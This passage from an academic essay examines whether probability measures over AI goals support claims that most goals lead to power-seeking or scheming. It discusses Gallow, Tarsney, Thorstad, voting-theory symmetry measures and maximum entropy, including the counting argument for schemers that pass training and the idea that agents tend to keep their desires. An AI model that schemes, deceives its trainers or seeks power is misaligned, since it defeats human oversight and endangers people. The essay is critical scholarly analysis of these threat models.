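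which can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. With independent exponential utilities it is 4/9.

The other two propositions assume what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, in which the description of a world includes what the agent did, so no world can result from two different acts. He defends this assumption with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of π. When we ask whether it would pause to use humanity's atoms for something else, we should allow that it might prefer to keep calculating. The assumption also affects Tarsney's first two propositions, because if an outcome records whether the agent sought power, the branch with power can never include the exact lotteries of the branch without it. Any comparison must then use a relabelled copy, as in Proposition 3, so it too depends on permutation invariance.

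Gallow's Proposition 4 also assumes that all utilities have the same normal distribution. The probability that an act is the best one then increases as it leaves less to chance, if the other acts stay the same. For an act that leads to worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

σ √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where σ is the standard deviation for a single world. This is σ for an act with a certain result, but only 0.1σ for one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred worlds. A certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad, whereas averaging over many worlds brings an act's expected utility close to μ. In a choice between one certain result and two even gambles on two worlds each, the agent picks the certain result with probability 0.37 instead of 1/3. If each gamble covers a hundred worlds, the probability rises to about 0.48.

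This bias toward leaving less to chance is fragile. Suppose an agent chooses between one certain outcome and two even gambles, each over two other outcomes. If the agent values only one of the five outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one it values, it picks the certain outcome with probability 1/5 and each gamble with probability 2/5, so it favours acts that leave more to chance. This distribution over utilities is permutation invariant, but the utilities are not independent. Even with independent exponential utilities, the agent picks the certain outcome with probability of only about 0.31, which is less than 1/3.

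| Utilities | m is at least 3/4 | Agent prefers ruling out one outcome | Agent picks the certain result over two even gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Independent uniform | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Independent exponential | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Independent exponential, signs reversed | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| One outcome good, the rest equally bad | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

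Proposition 5 sets a lower bound. In a grand-world decision with n acts, randomly sampled desires make any given act the best with a probability of at least

1/2^(n−1).

By Proposition 3, the act beats each of its n − 1 rivals with probability 1/2. If it beats one rival, its expected utility is probably high, which makes it more likely to beat the others too. So the probability of beating them all is at least the product of these probabilities, (1/2)^(n − 1). With three acts the bound is 1/4, and with eleven it is about 0.001, whereas an equal share would be about 0.09. The proof uses both the reversal symmetry and independence. Permutation invariance alone does not guarantee the bound, since the certain result in the five-outcome example has a probability of only 1/5.

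### Pairs of plans and first steps

Gallow's equal odds for pairs of acts are compatible with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which concern the best of all the options rather than the better of two. In Pac-Man, an agent with random preferences is as likely to prefer the ghost to the cherry as the reverse, yet it prefers the ghost to both fruits only a third of the time. A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, similarly argued that almost all of the best long plans could begin by improving technology, even if each plan in any given pair is equally likely to be the better one.

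Gallow finds that random agents tend to favour choices that allow more choices later. In one example, an agent sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are 1,000 prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, it takes the first with probability 1/1,000. Similar reasoning implies that agents are more likely to keep their desires than to change them. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between a and b, whereas new desires would make it choose a. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, it keeps them with probability 2/3, because two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping them. Permutation invariance is enough for both findings, because it makes each possible outcome equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

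Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards self-preservation. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, an agent with normally distributed desires is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Similarly, getting rid of humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force more decisions on it.

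The commenter proposed a more realistic test. A list of 1,000 numbers would describe the state of the world at each of a million steps, and the agent could edit those numbers or increase its ability to edit them later. The commenter expected most agents with random utilities to gain control early and use it later. Gallow had no idea which of two effects would be larger. More plans may begin by seeking power, which favours that first step, but such plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them under normally distributed desires. It seems to me that the commenter poses the question correctly, because a claim about power-seeking concerns what the best plans have in common. But the answer would also depend on the environment and the distribution of utilities.

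### Similar worlds

Several commenters on Gallow's draft rejected independence because they thought an agent should value similar worlds similarly. Under independence, if we learn that an agent loves a world with 1,000 staples, we learn nothing about how it values a world with 1,001 staples, just as we learn nothing about how it values a world with no staples and a flourishing humanity.

The objection applies to Tarsney's conditions too, even though he does not assume independence. Permutation invariance allows the utilities of outcomes to be correlated, but requires every pair to have the same correlation. It also gives a probability of 1/3 that the agent ranks the flourishing world between the two staple worlds, which is hard to believe of an agent that cares about staples, people or both. If the utilities are normal, and those of the two staple worlds have a correlation of 0.9 while that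 of the flourishing world is independent of both, the probability falls to about 0.10. Under this distribution, only the two staple worlds are interchangeable.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how this affects the permutation counts by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this conclusion, we can easily deal with dangerous AI by offering it a Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and value them similarly, but then we would have to give up the kind of counting that made shutdown seem unattractive in the first place.

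The results of permutation invariance depend on how finely someone divides the world into outcomes, a problem similar to the one with w and w². With shutdown and two active outcomes, permutation invariance gives shutdown a probability of 1/3 of being the agent's favourite. If we replace shutdown with 98 dreams, the probability that the favourite is a dream is 0.98. If utilities are instead normal, with a correlation of 0.99 between any two dreams and zero between every other pair of outcomes, that probability is about 0.41.

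Thorstad makes a related point with an example in which someone values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations rank a crime highest, up from one of two, yet the longer list of crimes barely affects how likely the person is to commit one. The example is persuasive partly because we know a lot about how people acquire their values, and someone who knows nothing about an AI's training could reply that they have no such knowledge about the AI. Dreamland is the stronger case because it relies only on the similarity of the outcomes.

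Gallow replied to the commenters that anyone who rejects his distribution should say which one to use instead. He had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. His demand is fair when made of people who defend that claim, since they need a distribution too. It is weaker against critics who think that no privileged measure exists, and it does not justify using his distribution to predict what an AI will do.

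One commenter proposed a Gaussian process as an alternative. This is a distribution over functions in which the utilities of any finite set of worlds are jointly normal, with correlations that can depend on how similar the worlds are. If every world has the same mean utility, Gallow's Proposition 3 still holds, because reversing all desires leaves the distribution unchanged. But Proposition 5 can fail. Suppose an agent can make 1,000, 1,001 or 1,002 staples, and its utility varies smoothly with the number. Over such a short range the utility is nearly a straight line, so the best choice is almost always at one end, and the probability of choosing 1,001 is close to zero, well below the bound of 1/4. Proposition 4 can also fail in this case, because the three acts have equally certain results but very different probabilities of being best.

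A Gaussian process also requires someone to specify how similar any two worlds are. A world with 1,000 staples and one with 1,000 paperclips are nearly identical to an agent that values small metal objects, but very different to one that values only staples. Thorstad extends Gallow's argument and concludes that a case for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about what AI agents are like and what motivates them. A measure of similarity is one such assumption. Permutation invariance treats every pair of distinct worlds as equally different, so it cannot provide that measure.

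## The uniform measure on directions of preference

Permutation invariance does not constrain how much an agent values its second choice, so singling out one measure requires a further condition. The best proposal comes from voting theory. In a standard model there, the Impartial Culture, each voter draws a strict ranking of the candidates at random, with all rankings equally likely. Durand and colleagues wanted to extend this model to voters who also have strengths of preference. Infinitely many distributions over utilities qualify, because the extension only has to treat the candidates alike and the voters as independent. They proved that adding a condition on the distances between preferences singles out one of these distributions.

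### Distances between goals

Once we remove duplicate descriptions and the point for total indifference, the goals over three outcomes form a circle, the goals over four form the surface of a ball, and the goals over more outcomes form higher-dimensional spheres. We could still stretch these shapes without changing which goals lie on them, so "evenly spread" has no meaning yet.

A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two points. A Riemannian metric builds up distances by giving a length to every tiny step from every point, and the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps. These step lengths also determine the area of every region, so each Riemannian metric has a uniform measure, in which probability is proportional to area. A geodesic is a path that takes the shortest route between any two nearby points on it, such as a great circle on a globe.

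The theorem also needs projective lines. If two goals u and v are not exact opposites, the compromises between them are the weighted sums au + bv, with a and b positive. Durand and colleagues prove that u, v and their compromises are the only goals, apart from total indifference, that rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever both u and v do. These goals form a segment on the sphere. Allowing negative weights as well extends the segment to a full projective line, which is a closed loop around the sphere.

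The round metric measures the angle between two goals. From each list of utilities, subtract its average, then divide by its length, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If the results are û and v̂, the distance is

d(u, v) = arccos(Σ ûᵢ v̂ᵢ).

With four outcomes A, B, C and D, an agent that values only A has utilities (1, 0, 0, 0), and one that values only B has (0, 1, 0, 0). Their directions of preference are about 109.5 degrees apart. The even compromise (1, 1, 0, 0) is about 54.7 degrees from each, so it lies halfway along the shortest path between them.

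### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are n ≥ 4 outcomes, and take any Riemannian metric on the space of goals, excluding total indifference. Durand and colleagues prove that the following two statements are equivalent.

1. The metric meets two conditions:
   - (a) For any two goals that are not exact opposites, the goals that respect all their shared preferences form a segment of a geodesic.
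   - (b) Permuting the outcomes leaves all distances between goals unchanged.
2. The metric is the round metric multiplied by a positive constant.

The constant disappears when we scale the total area to one, so all metrics that meet both conditions give the same uniform distribution. It is also the only distribution that every rotation and reflection of the sphere leaves unchanged, because these form a compact group that acts transitively on the sphere.

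Many metrics satisfy condition (b) alone, because we can enlarge the round metric around some goals and shrink it around others in any smooth pattern that stays the same when we reorder the outcomes. Condition (a) is much more restrictive. It allows only the uniform measures we could get by drawing jointly normal utilities with equal means and keeping their direction. The variances and correlations can still vary, but with four outcomes, five numbers are enough to specify such a measure. Condition (b) then fixes these five numbers.

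The proof starts from Eugenio Beltrami's theorem, published in the 1860s, that a surface has the same curvature everywhere if we can map it so that its geodesics become straight lines. For example, a lamp at the centre of a globe projects great circles onto a flat screen as straight lines. Condition (a) makes the geodesics projective lines, so the space of goals has constant curvature. The curvature is positive because the space closes up like a sphere. The metric is therefore that of a round sphere, though the goals' positions on it might be distorted.

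Matching goals to points on that round sphere sends lines to lines, and any matching that does this comes from a linear change of the utilities. So the metric measures angles as the round metric does, but perhaps after stretching the utilities in some directions. Condition (b) rules out the stretching because it requires the n goals of caring about a single outcome to be equally far from one another, and only the ordinary way of measuring angles achieves that.

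Condition (a) excludes a natural alternative, which gives the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1 and measures distances along the resulting surface. With four outcomes, this surface consists of twelve flat squares, and spreading probability evenly over them gives the same distribution over goals as independent uniform utilities. An agent that values only A, with utilities (1, 0, 0, 0), and one that values B and D equally, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 1), are both indifferent between B and D, and so is every compromise between them. The path of compromises is about 2.41 long. A path through (1, 1, 0, ½) is only about 2.24 long, but condition (a) does not allow this shortcut because the agent halfway along it prefers B to D.

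The theorem fails with three outcomes. All goals then lie on a circle, and every arc is a geodesic segment whatever the metric, so condition (a) excludes nothing. Durand and colleagues give the cube edges as an example that meets both conditions without being round. The share of agents whose second choice is at least three quarters of the way up from worst to best is 0.25 on the edges and 0.232 on the round circle. We can avoid this problem by treating the three outcomes as part of a longer list. If we then ignore the extra outcomes, the round measure on the longer list becomes the round measure on the shorter one, so the share is 0.232.

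### Why should compromises lie on shortest paths?

Durand and colleagues motivate condition (a) with an example in which Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences. They think it reasonable to assume that, unless Betty argues "in a quite convoluted way", Alice's preferences follow a shortest path to Betty's, and the two still agree throughout on whatever they agreed on at the start.

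This is plausible for two people discussing candidates, but it is hard to find a counterpart for AI goals. Training changes a network's parameters. A network that starts out valuing only A and ends up valuing B and D equally could easily come to value B before D. It would then prefer B to D for a while, which condition (a) rules out along a shortest path.

The story also describes how goals change, but a measure has to describe how common they are. Great circles are the shortest routes on Earth even though people do not live evenly over its surface. We have to assume that equal areas should have equal probability to get from the round metric to the uniform distribution, which is the principle of indifference applied to areas.

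The way utilities arise might provide a better reason. If an AI's utility for each outcome were the sum of many small, independent influences, the utilities would be roughly jointly normal. If their means were also equal, the direction of preference would follow one of the distributions that condition (a) allows. But this claim about training could well be false, and it does not determine the variances or correlations.

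A distance can instead reflect how much an agent could lose by pursuing the wrong reward, but Skalse and Abate found that such distances are unique only up to constant factors. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for constructing them that allows many measures of a reward function's size in the step that removes scale. For utilities over outcomes, these would include the gap between best and worst, which leads to the surface with flat squares, and the square root of the sum of squares, which leads to the round sphere. So this criterion does not decide between uniform and normal utilities, although it is clearly relevant to AI safety. Condition (a) does decide between them, but it has no obvious bearing on AI.

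### Drawing a goal at random

To draw a goal from the round measure:

1. Draw an independent utility for each outcome from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Subtract the average of these utilities from each of them.
3. Divide by the length of the resulting list.

Suppose the draw is (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 1.6). The average is 0.3, and subtracting it gives (0.2, −1.5, 0, 1.3). Dividing this vector by its length, which is about 2, gives a goal of about (0.10, −0.75, 0, 0.65).

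The method works for the same reason as with three outcomes, because a list of independent normal draws is equally likely to point in any direction. Subtracting the average projects that list at right angles onto the lists that sum to zero, and the result is equally likely to point in any direction among them.

Durand (2014) wrote code for this as part of SVVAMP, a program that simulates elections. The code can subtract the average after dividing by the length, which gives the same direction as subtracting first. It skips the subtraction by default, so users who want the theorem's measure have to set the "stretching" parameter to 0.

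### Splitting one outcome into two

The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given. Suppose the outcomes are A, B₁, B₂ and C, where B₁ and B₂ differ only in the colour of some staples. Someone who ignores the colour sees three outcomes, A, B and C, where B is an even chance of B₁ or B₂. How often is B the best of the three?

Subtracting the average and dividing by the length do not change which outcome is best, so we can work with the original normal draws. The utility of B is the average of two independent draws, so its variance is 1/2, while A and C each have a variance of 1. B is best when B − A and B − C are both positive, writing each letter for the utility of its outcome. Both differences have a variance of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Their covariance is 1/2, because B is all they share, so their correlation is 1/3. Two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation r are both positive with probability

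1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

For r = 1/3 this is about 0.304. For A to be best, A − B and A − C must both be positive. Their variances are 3/2 and 2 and their covariance is 1, so r = 1/√3 and the probability is about 0.348, the same as for C. If we had started with A, B and C as the full list, each would have had probability one third.

The mismatch also occurs when we start with five outcomes and merge two, leaving four, so it doesn't arise just because the theorem does not cover three outcomes. B is then the best of the four with a probability of about 0.206, and each of the others with a probability of about 0.265. The round measure on the shorter list gives each a probability of 0.25.

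The merged distribution still satisfies condition (a), because a compromise between two goals remains a compromise after the merger. It fails condition (b), because B is no longer interchangeable with A and C. The round measure is therefore unique for each list of outcomes, but the measures for different lists are inconsistent with one another, and the theorem does not determine which list to use.

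We can restore consistency by giving each outcome a weight and using the weights when we take averages and sums of squares. If B has a weight of 1/2 and A and C have 1/4 each, the weighted round measure gives the same values as the longer list, 0.304 and 0.348. Varying B's weight can give B any probability between 1/4 and 1/2 of being the best of the three. We then need a measure over outcomes before we can define one over goals, and equal weights for outcomes need as much justification as equal weights for goals did.

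*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) makes the same choice explicit in its distance between rewards. The method removes potential shaping, then calculates the correlation between two rewards over a "coverage distribution", which sets how much each possible step counts. For utilities over final outcomes with equal weights, this correlation is the cosine of the round distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes all plausible steps, and in their experiments the distances changed little across a range of such distributions. That stability is enough for comparing two given rewards, but it does not show that the share of all goals with some property would be equally stable.

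### When one outcome is special

Interchangeability can also fail because one outcome differs in kind from the rest. In *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, Durand (2015) considers voters who approve of some candidates and disapprove of others. He represents the threshold of approval as an imaginary candidate with utility 0, which the permutations leave in place. With at least three real candidates, conditions (a) and (b) now determine the metric only up to a constant and a free parameter, ρ, which controls how far voters tend to approve or disapprove of all the candidates together.

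The same mathematics applies to an AI for which shutdown is special and three other outcomes are interchangeable. To draw a goal, we draw three independent normal utilities, multiply their average by ρ, leave their differences from the average unchanged, and give shutdown a utility of 0. If ρ is 1, the AI prefers shutdown to the other three outcomes when all three draws are negative, which has a probability of 1/8. If ρ is 2, the probability is 1/4, as it would be if all four outcomes were interchangeable. The probability falls towards 0 as ρ shrinks and rises towards 1/2 as ρ grows. Durand used ρ = 1 in his simulations as an intermediate case, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer that value.

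Shutdown is the most important outcome in arguments about power-seeking, and few people would call it interchangeable with the others. If it is not interchangeable, the uniqueness result does not apply to those arguments.

### A neutral reference

Durand and colleagues offer the round measure as a neutral baseline for comparison. They think models of real preferences should come from observation and experiment. If a survey found many more voters in some region than the baseline predicts, that would reveal a trend in the population. They also advise including any further information about the options, such as the candidates' positions on a political spectrum. The similarity between a world with 1,000 staples and one with 1,001 is information of this kind, so their advice counts against using the round measure for most AI goals.

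Researchers have used the measure mainly to simulate elections. In his thesis, Durand drew 10,000 random electorates of 33 voters and five candidates to see how often a group of voters could gain by voting insincerely. The uniqueness of the round measure matters only for voting systems that use strengths of preference as well as rankings, such as approval voting, because for systems that use only rankings it gives the same results as the Impartial Culture. For systems that use strengths of preference, Durand had to choose ρ. He also ran simulations based on a political spectrum and analysed data from real elections.

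Other work in voting theory does not rely on a privileged measure. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, assume only that relabelling the candidates leaves the distribution of utilities unchanged. They build on an earlier result that the voting rule with the highest expected total utility gives each place in a voter's ranking a score equal to the expected utility of the candidate in that place. With three candidates and zero points for last place, second place scores half as much as first if utilities are uniform, and a third as much if they are exponential. Armstrong and Mattei extend the result to other ways of adding up welfare and state the best rule as a function of the distribution. An argument about AI goals could likewise state the share of schemers as a function of the measure and leave readers to judge which measures are credible.

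## Choosing the distribution of greatest entropy

The maximum-entropy method starts from known facts about the goal rather than from symmetries. Jaynes thought it might be the final answer for discrete possibilities, but he also needed symmetry for continuous ones.

### Equal weights and exponential weights

For n goals with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

now with natural logarithms. The proof that equal weights have the greatest entropy when there are no further facts uses the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = 1/(npᵢ) gives

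H − ln n = Σ pᵢ ln(1/(npᵢ)) ≤ Σ pᵢ(1/(npᵢ) − 1) ≤ 0.

Equal weights reach ln n, and every other distribution falls short.

Known facts constrain the choice of distribution. Jaynes accepts only "testable" information, meaning information that one can check any proposed distribution against. "The average planning horizon is 2.5 years" is testable, unlike "the developers seemed nervous."

Suppose the known fact is that a quantity f, with the value fᵢ for goal i, has average F. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, we look for the point where the derivative of

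−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F)

with respect to every pᵢ is zero. This gives −ln pᵢ − 1 + μ + λfᵢ = 0, and therefore

pᵢ = e^(λfᵢ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and λ makes the average equal F. Goals with the same f get the same probability. For three goals with planning horizons of 1, 2 and 3 years and an average of 2.5, the probabilities are about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. If the average is 2, which equal weights would give anyway, λ is zero and the fact changes nothing.

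### Goals as bit strings

Suppose each goal is a string of zeros and ones, such as a program that scores outcomes. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, counting the empty string as length zero. Without a constraint, no distribution over all strings has the greatest entropy, because equal weights on N strings give an entropy of ln N, which grows without limit as N increases.

Now fix the mean length at L. Each string of n bits gets probability e^(λn)/Z, so the distribution is uniform within each length. The probability of getting some string of n bits is 2ⁿ times as large. Writing r for 2e^λ, this is

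P(n) = (1 − r)rⁿ,

a geometric distribution with mean r/(1 − r). Setting that mean to L gives r = L/(L + 1), and so

P(50 bits or more) = (L/(L + 1))⁵⁰.

For L = 10 this is about 0.009, and for L = 100 it is about 0.61. If every goal that is good for humanity takes at least 50 bits to write down, such goals are very unlikely when L = 10 but could be common when L = 100. The difference comes entirely from L, which the method does not determine. As L grows, each extra bit comes closer to halving a string's probability, much as in measures derived from random programs.

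Whether a maximum exists also depends on which quantity we average. If we fix the mean logarithm of the length, there is again no maximum. Moving a small probability ε to strings of length n adds about εn ln 2 to the entropy but only about ε ln n to the fixed average, so we can make the entropy as large as we like while barely changing that average. Landes and colleagues discuss similar failures in a system of probabilities for logical languages, where some sets of constraints have no distribution of greatest entropy.

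Suppose instead that we know only that no goal is longer than 100 bits. If the possibilities are strings, nearly all of them are close to the maximum length, so the probability that a goal has 50 bits or more is almost exactly one. If the possibilities are lengths, that probability is 51/101, or about 0.50.

Even with good data, researchers have to turn them into a constraint. Suppose they could read the goals of a few trained AIs and found an average length of 10 bits. The usual rule sets L to the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out other ways to build constraints from data and finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory. A more cautious researcher might conclude only that L lies between 8 and 13. Entropy is then greatest at L = 13, and the probability that a goal is 50 bits or longer rises from 0.009 at L =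 10 to 0.025.

### Continuous goals and the reference measure

For a continuous quantity, the obvious formula for entropy is −∫ p ln p dx, but its value depends on the choice of variable. For example, the AI's weight on human welfare, w, could be distributed uniformly in w or uniformly in w². Calculated in terms of w, the entropies of these two distributions are 0 and −0.19, so the first has the greater entropy. Calculated in terms of w², they are −0.31 and 0, so the second does.

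Jaynes repaired the formula by treating a continuous quantity as the limit of a large number N of separate points. Let m(x) be the density of these points, scaled to a total of one. A point near x then has probability p(x)/(N m(x)), and the ordinary entropy of all the points is ln N plus

H = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

Since ln N is the same for every distribution, we can drop it. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so H no longer depends on the notation. The function m is the reference measure. If we fix the average of f, the solution becomes

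p(x) = m(x)e^(λf(x))/Z.

With no constraint, λ is zero and p = m. The inequality used for equal weights confirms this by showing that H is at most zero and equals zero only when p = m. So someone who knows nothing beyond m gets m back, and the method cannot justify the choice of m. Jaynes accepted this. He wrote that m is already, apart from a constant factor, the distribution that describes complete ignorance, and that maximum entropy could not be a full solution until someone had a way to find m.

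Opinions differ on what m represents. Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, suggests treating it as a geometric factor that describes the coordinate system, rather than as the kind of information that measurements provide. Bricogne (2006), in *The maximum-entropy principle in a general context*, a chapter for crystallographers, calls it the "prior prejudice". Karbelkar's reading is natural for positions in a crystal, where physical volume exists independently of the coordinates. Goals have no obvious counterpart to volume, so Bricogne's term fits them better.

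Jaynes derived m from symmetry, using the transformation groups he also used for the chord. In one example, θ is the unknown probability that an experiment succeeds, and a large population holds conflicting beliefs about θ because its members have read different newspapers. A new piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor. If the population is in a state of "total confusion", the evidence shifts individual opinions but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The density of the odds must therefore keep the same form under every change of scale, as the density of w did when the units were unknown. This makes m(θ) proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

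Any gap in the symmetry argument carries over to the entropy calculation, whether the group allows many measures, none, or only one of infinite size. But a good constraint can make the choice of m matter less, for example if we somehow knew that w averages 0.7.

| Reference measure | w above 0.5, no constraint | w above 0.5, average 0.7 | w below 0.1, average 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in w | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
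| Uniform in w² | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.007 |
| 1/(w(1 − w)), with ever wider symmetric cut-offs | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the constraint, the first two measures almost agree on how likely the AI is to care more about welfare than staples. The constraint does much less to reduce disagreement about how likely the AI is to be nearly indifferent to welfare, with answers ranging from under 1% to 30%. The third measure has infinite total size, so without cut-offs no distribution maximizes entropy. As the cut-offs widen, the maximum-entropy distribution approaches one with 70% of the probability on AIs that care only about welfare and 30% on AIs that care only about staples.

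### Training as a constraint

The most important fact in the counting argument is that the AI scores well in training. Taken strictly, this says that the goal belongs to the set A of goals that pass. Among distributions confined to A, the one with the greatest entropy relative to m is

p(g) = m(g)/m(A) for goals g in A, and zero elsewhere.

The method deletes the failing goals and scales up the rest, which is also what ordinary conditional probability prescribes. If S is the set of goals that lead to scheming, the share of schemers is the share that m had already given them among the goals that pass:

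m(S and A)/m(A).

Suppose m gives 6% to goals that pass by scheming, 2% to goals that pass without it and 92% to goals that fail. The strict constraint turns these into 75%, 25% and zero. If m had instead given 2% to goals that pass by scheming and 6% to goals that pass without it, the scheming goals would have ended up with 25%. Training performance rules out the same goals in both cases, so it cannot help us choose between the two measures.

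A looser constraint fixes only the average training score, which gives p(g) = m(g)e^(λs(g))/Z for a goal with score s(g). Goals with equal scores keep the proportions they had under m, but those proportions change if scheming slightly lowers performance. Suppose non-schemers score 1, schemers score 0.99, and there are initially three schemers for every non-schemer. Schemers then make up about 65% of the high scorers with λ = 50, and about 2% with λ = 500. The required average determines λ, so calculating the schemers' share requires knowing how strongly training favours small improvements. Their share also falls only if they perform measurably worse, whereas the counting argument assumes they can do as well as anyone.

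### The case from consistency

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave the best-known argument for maximising entropy rather than some other measure of spread. They derived the rule from requirements of consistency. The result should be unique, and it should not depend on the coordinates or on the order in which we list the possibilities. It should also be the same whether we handle information about a separate group of possibilities within that group or within the whole, and whether we handle separate information about separate systems one system at a time or jointly.

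These axioms describe how to revise an earlier distribution, so they presuppose something in the role of m. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, reported that the axioms do not yield the principle when there are finitely many possibilities. They added an axiom that new information should leave the earlier estimate unchanged if the two already agree.

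The requirement about separate systems matters most. Suppose we know that an AI's goal is long-term with probability 0.3 and concerns humans with probability 0.6, but know nothing about how the two features are related. Maximizing entropy treats the features as independent, so a long-term goal that concerns humans has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities, another sensible way to spread them out, gives 0.20 instead, which introduces a correlation we have no evidence for.

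Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, finds that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. It is reasonable to demand that a rule respect independence when we know that two systems are independent. It is much stronger to demand that a rule infer independence whenever we have no information about a connection. With only the reasonable part of the axioms, Uffink shows, a whole family of rules survives, each of which maximises a Rényi entropy,

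ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q),

for some positive number q. As q approaches 1 this becomes ordinary entropy, and q = 2 is the rule that minimises the sum of squares.

The choice of q can matter as much as the choice of L. With q = 2 and a mean length of 10 bits, the probability of a single string falls linearly with its length and reaches zero at about 13 bits. The probability of a string of 50 bits or more is therefore exactly zero, instead of 0.009. With a mean length of 100 bits, that probability is almost exactly one, instead of 0.61. All members of the family give equal weights when there are no constraints, so the choice of q matters only when there are some.

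Researchers in statistical physics have taken the alternatives seriously. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises abandoning the ordinary form for strongly correlated systems, where the strong independence axiom often fails. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes that because a uniform distribution is completely uninformative, it should never reveal the value of a parameter such as q. Of the entropies in the two broad families it examines, only Rényi's passes this test. The test narrows the choice of formula, but q must still be learned from informative data, which a counting argument does not have.

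Jaynes defended the ordinary formula differently, by counting. If an experiment is repeated M times, the number of sequences of results with given frequencies is roughly e^(MH), where H is the entropy of those frequencies. Among 1,000 AIs, the frequencies under which the two features are independent can arise in roughly 55 times as many ways as those with 0.20 in place of 0.18. For 10,000 AIs, the ratio exceeds 10¹⁷. Jaynes doubted that any other formula could reproduce this connection between entropy and the number of sequences.

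The argument is strong for dice or for molecules in a gas, but it counts every sequence of results equally, which is equal weighting again at the level of sequences. Jaynes also limited his claim of agreement with real frequencies to calculations that include all the constraints operating in the experiment. Around 1900, the entropy that physicists measured in real systems was lower than J. Willard Gibbs's calculations predicted, and the missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes counted this as a success because the failed prediction pointed towards quantum theory. A prediction about the goals of trained AIs would still be wrong if it failed, though the failure might be informative in the same way.

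### Caution as a reason for equal weights

Objective Bayesians hold that evidence largely determines how strongly a rational person should believe something, and that where it doesn't, beliefs should be as even as possible. Jon Williamson's *Justifying the Principle of Indifference* (2018) defends keeping beliefs even as a way to limit the damage from being wrong.

Williamson sets out four conditions on the loss someone should expect from a belief. Fully believing a truth incurs no loss, the loss grows as belief in the truth falls, the loss on a proposition depends only on the belief in that proposition, and losses on independent matters add up. Together, these conditions imply that the loss is proportional to minus the logarithm of the degree of belief. Williamson then recommends the belief with the smallest expected loss in the worst case that the evidence allows.

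Suppose there are four possible goals and, for simplicity, that only losses on the goals themselves count. Someone who gives the goals equal weights loses 2 bits whichever goal the AI has. Someone who gives 0.7 to one goal and 0.1 to each of the others loses only about 0.5 bits if the favoured goal is the true one, but about 3.3 bits if it is not, so equal weights have the smaller worst-case loss.

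Williamson's strongest version of the principle requires equal weights whenever the evidence permits them, even if the evidence is lopsided. If we learn that the chance of the first of four goals lies between 0.2 and 0.9, its probability should stay at 0.25. If we learn that the chance is at least 0.4, maximum entropy gives that goal 0.4, the lowest value the evidence allows, and each of the others 0.2.

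This rule is reasonable for someone who must act without knowing which decisions are coming, but it helps much less in estimating how common schemers are. Williamson himself argues that indifference goes well beyond the evidence and should therefore be justified on practical grounds. A belief can be prudent in this sense even if training produces goals in entirely different proportions. The argument also takes permutation invariance as a premise, since it assumes that the way losses are combined stays the same when we permute the basic possibilities. In AI safety, moreover, we do know something about which mistakes would be worse. Overlooking a schemer could do far more harm than suspecting a harmless AI, which is a reason for caution in choosing safeguards but isn't evidence of what share of goals lead to scheming.

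Williamson's argument applies to a finite set of possibilities, the most specific ones that a particular agent can express. An agent that can distinguish staples by colour would therefore spread its beliefs differently from one that cannot.

### Conflicts with conditional probability

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a more technical objection in 1971. In the example of three goals with planning horizons of 1, 2 and 3 years, the method gives the middle goal a probability of 1/3 before we know anything about the average horizon. If we learn that the average is 2 years, the probability stays at 1/3. If we learn that it is anything else, the probability falls. For an average of 2.5 years, it falls to 0.27. But by the ordinary rules of probability, a present probability must equal the average of the probabilities we might have after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each is.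 None of the later values is above 1/3, so the present value can be 1/3 only if we are already certain that the average horizon is exactly 2 years, which contradicts the assumption that we know nothing about it.

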